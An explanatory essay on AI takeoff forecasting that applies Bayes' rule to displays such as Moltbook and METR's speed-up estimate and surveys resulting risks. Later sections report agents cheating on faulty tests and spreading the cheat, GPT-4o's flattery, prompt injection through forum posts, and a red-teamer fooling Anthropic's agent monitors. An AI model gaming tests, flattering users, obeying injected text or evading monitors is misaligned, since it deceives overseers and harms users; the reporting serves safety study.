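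This is more relevant to takeoff than another coding score, because open-ended research is part of what AI has to automate. However, a rejection doesn't show how far a paper fell short, so agents could improve from hopeless to nearly acceptable over a year without a single acceptance. To show that the gap is growing, researchers need repeated scores on both kinds of task. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

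Patel's reply also applies here. An AI company doesn't need its agents to write papers that satisfy reviewers if those agents can find changes that lower a model's loss. Agents that are bad at explaining why a result matters might still find many such changes, at least while the existing research programme has easy improvements left.

They also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, more than progress in the technology. If AI designs a drug in a day, for example, clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, not as proof that nothing will change. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor first set out this outlook in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

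Slow institutions would slow progress in physical technology, which is Cotra's measure of takeoff, but not necessarily improvement inside an AI company. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that self-improving AI could create a discontinuity to which the normal technology framework would no longer apply. But he denies that any lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

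Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, argues that their best objections concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He adds that they have predicted capabilities poorly. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. That result should make people cautious about predicting slow AI progress in mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about judgement tasks, where models have had much less useful practice.

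### Where social skill belongs

Social skill covers both checkable tasks and judgement tasks. Much of the difference comes from how soon anyone can see the result, and how much of what matters the result captures:

| Social task | Available score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a popular post | Upvotes within hours | Whether anyone believed it or changed their behaviour |
| Haggling over a price | The agreed price within minutes | Whether the other side will deal again |
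| Keeping a religion going | Active members after several months | Whether the religion matters to them |
| Winning an election | The result after months or years | Whether another campaign would have done better |

AI companies could train models to write popular posts almost as easily as they train them to write code, because people supply votes quickly and in large numbers. But votes would become a worse measure of quality once models were trained to win them, which is an example of Goodhart's law. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and said that extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users had liked individual answers of a kind that made the model a worse adviser.

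Models can also practise with one another, which is faster than waiting for people. In haggling, the price gives each attempt a clear score. But a model may learn tricks that only work on other models, just as the agents in Melting Pot often did worse with strangers than with their training partners. Leading a community is even harder to practise, because trust takes months to build and a single betrayal can destroy it.

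Moltbook falls near the checkable end of this range. Reed's explanation of why models are good at coding also applies to Moltbook, because the Reddit threads in their training data are records of the task itself rather than descriptions of it. The agents' fluency is therefore what we would expect from Reed's explanation, and it gives little reason to think that gains in mathematics or coding spread to social life.

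An AI company could get better evidence by running an experiment. It would make two copies of a model that has finished its first stage of training and teach both to follow instructions and use tools. Only one would also receive long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no social tasks. Each copy would then run a community of human volunteers for three months, with the same scaffold and without knowing how the researchers would judge the result. The gains would be spreading if the copy trained on mathematics and code kept more members and settled more disputes in ways that both sides still accepted at the end, and if further training of the same kind widened its lead.

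## Revising a takeoff forecast by the right amount

The six checks establish what happened in a display and which abilities it took. A forecaster can then decide how far to move the forecast by asking how much more likely the display was under one view of AI progress than under another. This is a better guide than how strange the display looks, which is what most people go by.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

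new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Statisticians call the fraction the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence with a ratio of one changes nothing, however odd it looks.

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that general capability is growing faster than most forecasters assume. Some AI agents then start a religion. The forecaster thinks the chance of seeing this was 90% if general capability is growing that fast and 80% if it isn't. Dividing 90% by 80% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.28 and the probability from 20% to 22%.

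Suppose instead that the agents do something that had a 90% chance if the hypothesis is true but only a 10% chance if it is false. The ratio is 9, the odds rise to 2.25, and the probability rises to 69%. The two displays were equally likely if capability is growing fast and differ only in how likely they were if it is not, which excited observers seldom estimate.

The takeoff forecast depends on how likely the hypothesis is. If the forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 60% chance when the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance when it is false, the overall chance starts at 20%. The first display raises it to 21% and the second to 45%.

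The rule also applies when a display doesn't happen. If no agent had founded a religion, the first pair of numbers would give a ratio of 0.1/0.2, and the probability of the hypothesis would fall from 20% to 11%. The forecaster would have learned more from the absence of a religion than from its appearance. Before the event, the likely small rise and the unlikely larger fall average out to zero. So anyone who expects next month's AI news to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

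### How authorship and precedents change the ratio

Suppose the forecaster has moved to 69% and then learns that a person wrote the posts. People who want attention will write manifestos however fast AI is progressing, so the ratio becomes one and the probability goes back to 20%. It should not go lower, because a hoax about AI is not evidence that AI is weak.

Usually the forecaster only suspects a hoax. If there was a 50% chance that somebody would stage such a display whatever AI could do, the chance of seeing it was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is false. The ratio drops from 9 to about 1.7, so the forecaster ends up at 30% instead of 69%. A moderate suspicion therefore makes the display much weaker evidence, and it is reasonable to have that suspicion about the kinds of post that people most enjoy faking.

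The forecaster chose 10% on the assumption that agents would rarely behave this way unless capability was growing unusually fast. If older models also drifted into mysticism whenever two of them talked without a task, that assumption was wrong and 80% might be closer. Using 80% brings the forecast back down to 22%.

However, someone who searches through years of AI experiments after the event will find a rough precedent for almost anything. A precedent should raise the 10% figure only to the extent that older models did the same thing, about as often and under similar conditions.

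### What Moltbook was worth

By this measure, the religions and the talk of consciousness on Moltbook had a ratio only slightly above one. Some people revised their forecasts by much more than that would justify. In the blog post *Moltbook*, Matt Glassman compares first seeing the site with first seeing Napster and first using ChatGPT, and writes of having "significantly shifted my priors" in January 2026 towards an AI explosion being real and close. Glassman also concedes that nobody could tell whether the agents were acting independently of their owners. If nobody could tell, Moltbook justified only a small change, roughly like the one in the staged example. But Glassman was reacting to the whole month, which had brought one update after another in the same direction, so part of the shift may have rested on better evidence.

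Professional forecasters also shortened their timelines that quarter. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of coding time horizons and coding agents. An Automated Coder is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. OpenClaw was a product of better coding agents, so a forecaster who had already counted those agents and then shortened their timeline much further because of Moltbook would have counted the same progress twice.

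*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before, with a bigger change in method. People disagreed about what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so the forecasters switched to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of one means no help, so they track how quickly uplift minus one doubles. On that scale, going from 1.5 to 2 to 3 to 5 is steady exponential growth.

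### Why METR's November report counted for more

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs.

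An improbable result is strong evidence only if it was much more likely on a rival view. Every hand of cards is improbable, but most hands are no evidence about whether the dealer is cheating. The 4% matters because the speed-up was much more likely if AI research was already feeding back on itself. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the speed-up had a 50% chance if that rival view was true. That makes it 12.5 times more likely on the rival view, so a forecaster who had given that view a 20% probability should move to 76%. It is hard to think of a view of AI progress on which Moltbook's religions were 12 times more likely than on its rivals.

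Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years, much bigger than an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Cotra was judging the two by what they implied about progress, so it didn't matter that an attack makes a better story than a graph of benchmark scores.

People can agree on the ratio and still change their forecasts by different amounts. A ratio of 9 raises a 20% forecast by 49 percentage points but an 80% forecast by only 17. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had expected something of the kind, whereas Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who needed a major revision had made a mistake earlier, since Anthropic had already estimated a factor of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 six weeks before.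 That is a fair complaint against people who ignored Anthropic's estimate, but less fair to forecasters in general, because even when a perfect forecaster gives events a 4% chance, one in 25 of them happens.

### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), AI that could replace a company's human researchers, would arrive.

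| What they extended | Assumption | Predicted arrival of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research taste | It keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report | It grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The trend continues | Late 2027 |
| The uplift gained with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Each point adds more than the one before | July or December 2027 |
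| The AI Futures Model's simulated futures | Only those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The last method applies Bayes' rule by brute force. The model generates many possible futures, the forecasters throw out those that conflict with METR's estimate, and the rest become the new forecast. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because most of the futures that fit METR's estimate were growing even faster than that.

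The weakness of this method is that it keeps very few of the model's futures. If fewer than one in 25 contained such a speed-up, the forecast depends on unusual cases and may reflect how the model behaves at its extremes more than it reflects AI. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but came to no strong conclusion.

The five rows agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They rely heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's data about itself, so an error in either would move several of the dates together. The panel of similar models had the same problem, and its nine votes were worth about as much as two independent votes.

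All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

In many of the futures the group considers likely, those two forecasts leave only months between SAR and TED-AI, which is a fast takeoff. METR's evidence supports the first date better than the short gap. Davidson, who is less bullish than Lifland and colleagues, updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. A forecaster can move the start of takeoff a year earlier without changing their view of its speed.

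### Doubts about the evidence

The 76% figure above assumes the 1.7-fold speed-up was real, but forecasters had only an estimate. Suppose METR would always detect such a speed-up if it were real, but had a 20% chance of reporting one if it weren't. The chance of seeing such a report is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 on the rival view and 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.23 on the old one. The ratio falls from 12.5 to 2.6, and the forecaster's probability for the rival view falls to 39%. If the chance of a false alarm were 5%, that probability would be 60%.

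So the forecast depends heavily on how likely a false alarm was. METR's figure varied widely with the method of analysis. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

A real acceleration could also have a cause other than AI's help with research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting a late gain from reasoning training, and points out that progress in the industry's best models did not speed up twice. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents too, so anyone who credits AI for Anthropic's acceleration needs to explain why OpenAI, which had already sped up in 2024, did not speed up again.

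Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. The redactions have a likelihood ratio of about one, since a company would hide research secrets from competitors whether they pointed to fast or slow progress. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the private case is stronger than the public one. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who relies on that evidence is trusting METR's judgement, which is reasonable, but METR could be wrong.

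Other evidence suggests slower progress. Naam calculates that agents in the *AI 2027* scenario complete tasks more than 110 times as long as those completed by agents inside OpenAI and Google, at the same 80% success rate. Reality is therefore ahead of the scenario on one measure and far behind it on another. The conflict may be partly a difference between companies, because METR studied Anthropic and Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google. Still, anyone who moves a forecast earlier because of METR's report should also move it somewhat later because of Naam's numbers.

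### Mowshowitz's and Christiano's forecasts

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the recent updates but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

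Mowshowitz is cautious partly because small changes in an exponential trend move dates a long way. If SAR needs three more doublings of some measure after November 2026, a doubling time of four months puts it in November 2027, and one of five months puts it in February 2028. Nobody knows the doubling time to within a month, so he thinks a plan should neither assume there is time beyond 2027 nor fail if nothing happens in 2027.

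Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a gradual takeoff, now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. If a takeover would require superintelligence, his figures for the no-slowdown case imply that he puts the chance of superintelligence leading to a takeover within the year above 30%.

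*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his mind because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at work that can be checked. How much they should change a takeoff forecast depends on whether such gains spread to tasks that require judgement, and Christiano's one-in-three chance is hard to justify unless they do.

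These forecasts concern different events and deadlines, so they are closer than they look. Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree less than it seems. Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. In Patel's account of their debate, both considered the difference fairly small. Their odds differ by a factor of a little over four, and one solid piece of evidence could close most of that gap.

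### False alarms and missed progress

In June 2017 Facebook's AI researchers published an experiment in which two chatbots bargained over books, hats and balls. They gave each bot its own values for the items and rewarded it for what it won. The reward did not depend on speaking English, and when both bots learned at once, their messages drifted into repetitive strings of English words. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they let one learn while the other kept imitating human negotiators. Within weeks, news sites reported that Facebook had shut down an AI for inventing its own language.

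Bots rewarded only for the deals they made were likely to drift away from English whether or not AI was becoming more general, so the likelihood ratio was close to one. The people who mocked the headlines were right about the bots, but debunking the story was no reason to expect slow progress. In the same month, researchers at Google published the transformer, which made far fewer headlines.

Recently, forecasters have underestimated AI progress by more than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they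 predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
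| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In the two forecasts in the table, Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did. The worst miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

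Todd traces the slow forecasts to two habits. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. Todd also read test scores on the wrong scale. When an ability grows exponentially from a low level, going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects another two points each time will fall further and further behind.

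This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that test scores will rise slowly. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because most of Todd's measures are checkable tasks or revenue. Most forecasters expected little change in GDP and employment by now, and they were right. The wrong forecasts also share a cause, the continuation of the faster trend, so a dozen of them are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent mistakes would be.

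### Explaining away one display at a time

A sceptic can be right about every display and still end up with the wrong forecast. Suppose a sceptic starts the year at 20% and sees ten displays, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125. If they find an ordinary explanation for each display and round its ratio down to one, they will still be at 20% in December. But the ten ratios multiply to about 3.2, which should have moved them to 45%.

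That calculation works only if the displays are independent. Ten posts that copies of the same model wrote in one weekend are closer to one display than to ten. The evidence is stronger when the ten displays come from different models, tasks and companies, even if none is impressive alone.

The sceptics' best general reason for resisting, set out by Williams, is that crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, but the evidence can accumulate from ordinary results. Somebody who starts at 1% and sees three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, moves to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. Continued scepticism is sensible after the first result, but by the third a sceptic needs a better argument than the low starting point, which the calculation already includes.

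Enthusiasts make a version of this mistake too. If an enthusiast takes a religion among agents on a forum as a sign that agents are becoming general, and takes its collapse a week later as a sign only that they need longer time horizons, then no outcome could have lowered the enthusiast's forecast, and the episode can't count as evidence for it.

The best remedy is to write down, before the next display, what would change the forecast and by how much. The AI Futures Project's 4% was embarrassing because the group had published a model in August that anyone could check in November. A group that had only described its expectations as "fast" could have claimed that METR's result met them.

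People can still disagree about whether a written threshold has been met. In July 2026 Anthropic's safety policy defined a threshold for dramatic acceleration: progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. By November the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought METR's report showed it already had. METR's estimate of 1.9 was very close to the threshold of 2, and "plausibly" was open to interpretation.

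For a display like Moltbook, a forecaster could write that by June 2027 a group of agents on a private forum, with neutral prompts, will keep a joint project going for a month and achieve more than a single agent would with the same computing power. Suppose the forecaster gives this a 50% chance if general capability is growing faster than assumed and a 10% chance if not. Success would raise the 20% forecast to 56%, and failure would lower it to 12%. The note should also define the project, say how many attempts the agents get, and name a judge in advance, preferably someone who expects the opposite result.

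## Assessing the danger when no new ability is found

A display can leave a takeoff forecast unchanged and still reveal a serious danger. The harm an AI system can do depends on its abilities, but also on what its owner gives it access to, how many copies are running, and who acts on what it writes. The last three can change within days while the model stays the same. A model with no tools can do little worse than give its user bad advice, but one connected to the user's bank account can empty the account.

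The number of copies of an agent matters even if each one is very reliable. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 days of use. The owner of one agent would expect to wait about 270 years for an incident, but 150,000 agents would cause three every two days on average. Incidents might also cluster, because agents running on the same model tend to be vulnerable to the same tricks.

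### What Moltbook exposed

OpenClaw agents can use whatever files, programs and accounts their owners have opened to them, and on Moltbook they also read posts by strangers. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's post as text and can't reliably distinguish between them, so an attacker can hide orders in a post. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Lucas Valbuena ran a security test called ZeroLeaks on OpenClaw and reported that 91% of the injection attempts succeeded. Other attacks might have succeeded less often, but an attacker needs only one to work.

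The site's open database made this worse. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tried to warn Moltbook, pointed out that the exposed keys included the one for posting as Karpathy's agent. Karpathy had 1.9 million followers on X, so a fake investment tip from that agent could have fooled people who had never used Moltbook. Strangers could also have edited hostile instructions into posts that agents were already reading. And anyone who took over Moltbook's own server could have rewritten the instruction file and given orders to all the agents at once.

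Mowshowitz advised against giving an agent both access to Moltbook and information worth stealing, a rule that applies however clever the agent is.

He also argued that the damage would fall almost entirely on people who had chosen to take the risk, and compared them to someone who mounts a bazooka on a robot vacuum cleaner and then goes on holiday. He thought the experiment was worthwhile because it happened in public and exposed weaknesses while agents were still fairly harmless. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, agreed that it was better to see AI systems act strangely while people could still shut them down easily.

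This is a reasonable view of Moltbook's first weekend, but it doesn't apply to agents in general. An owner's computer usually holds other people's messages, and perhaps an employer's code. Those people didn't choose to take a risk. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes incidents in July 2026 in which AI agents hacked companies. Those companies didn't choose to take a risk either.

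### Safety training in an unfamiliar role

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to be honest, and they test the results mostly in situations they have thought of. Some of Moltbook's agents gave a fairly good imitation of evil plotting, and Alexander suspected that it would become real plotting if they became more competent. Their safety training ought to prevent that, but he wondered whether telling a model that it is a lobster on a forum could suspend that training.

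He thought that the agents might treat the plotting as a game and stop once a plan became serious, or that the forum might differ so much from training conditions that methods effective in a chat window would start to fail, a problem called *distribution shift*. The posts can't show which would happen, because almost none of the plots got far enough for an agent to have to choose whether to stop.

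An experimenter could use a private copy of the forum to make the agents either act on a harmful plan or refuse. The agents would start with idle talk about robbing a bank, then gain access to what looks like a real bank's system. If their training still works in this setting, they should refuse more often as the plan becomes more real.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* discusses a similar problem, *context-dependent misalignment*, which means bad behaviour that appears only in certain situations. The company judged the expected harm from severe, undiscovered forms to be low, but listed as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

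Testing can easily miss such behaviour. If one setting in 1,000 triggers it, a developer who tries 200 settings has an 82% chance of missing it (0.999²⁰⁰). If the public then tries 5,000 settings in a week, somebody will almost certainly find it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Two studies from November 2026 tested whether good behaviour in an agent working alone carries over to a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and wrote down each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

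Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could look at the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which the system automatically labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That gap probably overstates the effect, because accepted cheats turn up more often on problems where cheating is easy. When Vaid controlled what was in the record, a single accepted cheat still had a very large effect, raising the rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model.

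The 44% also needs explaining, since those agents had not seen an accepted cheat. Much of the cheating probably came from a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence and no teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without the sentence, four of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. A manager could easily write such a sentence without seeing any harm in it.

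Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating, because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

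Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Like the agents on the public wiki, these agents adjusted mostly to their immediate context.

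One OpenAI model accounted for about 80% of the agents, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so some models resist this pressure. But a developer who tested the main model only on its own would have seen it cheat 7% of the time, and could have deployed it in a team where nearly every agent cheated.

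### Problems that nobody in the team owns

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines a less obvious kind of failure. Either one agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

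Nobody could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 people, and even if the program treats nobody else, the average cost is $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

In each team, a manager split the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only one to five points for the two weaker models.

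The second task doesn't support the conclusion that the problem grows as models improve. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability, or from how the team did on another task.

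Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The link was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

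The 84% may be too high. A language model read the transcripts and recorded these behaviours with access to each run's outcome. It had to support its findings with quotations, but it may still have been more likely to report negligence in the runs that ended badly.

The tests of remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the results. Reviewing one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level or above it, although Opus 4.6 still fell eight points short on the recommender.

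All the models in this study were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may respond differently. The remedy changes how the team is organised and doesn't require a new model. Paliskara and colleagues found that a few instructions could greatly improve a team's performance, so similar reorganisation may make a team both safer and more capable.

### Danger from narrow abilities

The teams' failures came from ordinary abilities, badly arranged. A model can also be dangerous because of one exceptional ability. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first society-wide harms may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else. A malicious expert could misuse a model that is strong in biology even if it can't plan a holiday. The article also mentions GPT-4o, whose extreme flattery may have contributed to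 several suicides. That harm wouldn't have required brilliance, because a great many people confided in the model.

Transformer concedes that one risk, loss of control, does depend on general AI. A person who misuses a narrow model can supply the skills it lacks, such as obtaining materials, avoiding the police and changing the plan when something goes wrong. An AI acting against everyone's wishes has to do all of that itself.

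METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find evading the monitoring very hard. An agent that is excellent at hacking but has to plan in writing could fail simply because monitors can read its plans.

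Staying out of control for a long time would take even more skills, such as finding money and computing power while people search for the agent. It wouldn't take every skill, since an AI can hide from its developer without being good at medicine. A brief escape takes far fewer, as the hacks of companies in July showed. The argument that loss of control requires broad ability is therefore a good reason to doubt that a forum bot will take over the world, but little reason to doubt that it will do expensive damage over a weekend.

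### Thresholds for each domain

A model can become dangerous in one field before others, so AI companies' safety frameworks set separate *capability thresholds* for each field, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, a set of forecasts, OpenAI checks whether its models have reached levels called High and Critical in each dangerous domain, including biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has separate thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

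Thresholds can also depend on who is using the model. In the same forecasts, AI would be able to help experts develop new biological weapons by late 2026, but would not be able to help novices do so until early 2028. A novice needs the model to supply much more of the skill.

A general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can't replace these tests, because a model could cross the biology threshold while its average ability hardly changes. But ability thresholds can also miss an increase in risk when only the safeguards have changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, even though the models had not learned any more chemistry.

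Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though the blogger thought the company was less confident in that rating than before, because models now score near the maximum on its best tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

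These two judgements are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research, and faster research doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. In May, METR had agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research.

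Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private report, just below the threshold of twice the earlier pace. Anthropic, however, thought its own central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. A company that waits until it is sure it has crossed such a threshold will therefore act late, so it is sensible to act as soon as it has plausibly done so.

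### Matching the response to the finding

If a display shows an old ability in a new setting, the most useful responses change the setting. On Moltbook, that meant closing the database, replacing the keys and keeping agents that read strangers' posts away from private files. Owners and website operators can make these changes in hours, without waiting for a developer to retrain a model. For teams of coding agents, Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

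The developer should still add the new setting to its safety tests and check whether the behaviour appears in similar settings, because the same model will soon be used in others. If the model plots only when it plays a lobster, changing the forum's instructions may be enough. If it also plots when it plays a pirate and an office manager, the developer has to change the model.

If the gain is general, fixing one website is not enough, because the model can use its new ability elsewhere. The developer should repeat its tests in every dangerous domain, including those where the previous model was well below the threshold. It may also have to secure the model against theft, restrict who can use it, or delay its release. If the gain speeds up AI research, the developer needs to do this sooner, because the next model may arrive before it finishes testing this one.

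| Finding | First response | Who can act fastest |
|---|---|---|
| An old ability with too much access | Remove the access | Owners and website operators |
| Agents that behave worse in a group | Change the team's rules and name a safety lead | Whoever runs the team |
| A gain in one dangerous field | Test against that field's threshold and restrict use | The developer |
| A general gain | Repeat the tests in every field and reconsider the release | The developer, with outside testers |

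For the first few days, investigators often won't know which of these they are looking at. They can still start by cutting off the agent's access to passwords, which takes little effort, is easy to reverse and is useful in every case. Delaying a model by months is much more disruptive, so it needs better evidence, such as successive models improving on the same tests in several unrelated fields. An owner who cuts off access should save the agent's logs and memory files first, because investigators may never learn what it was doing without them.
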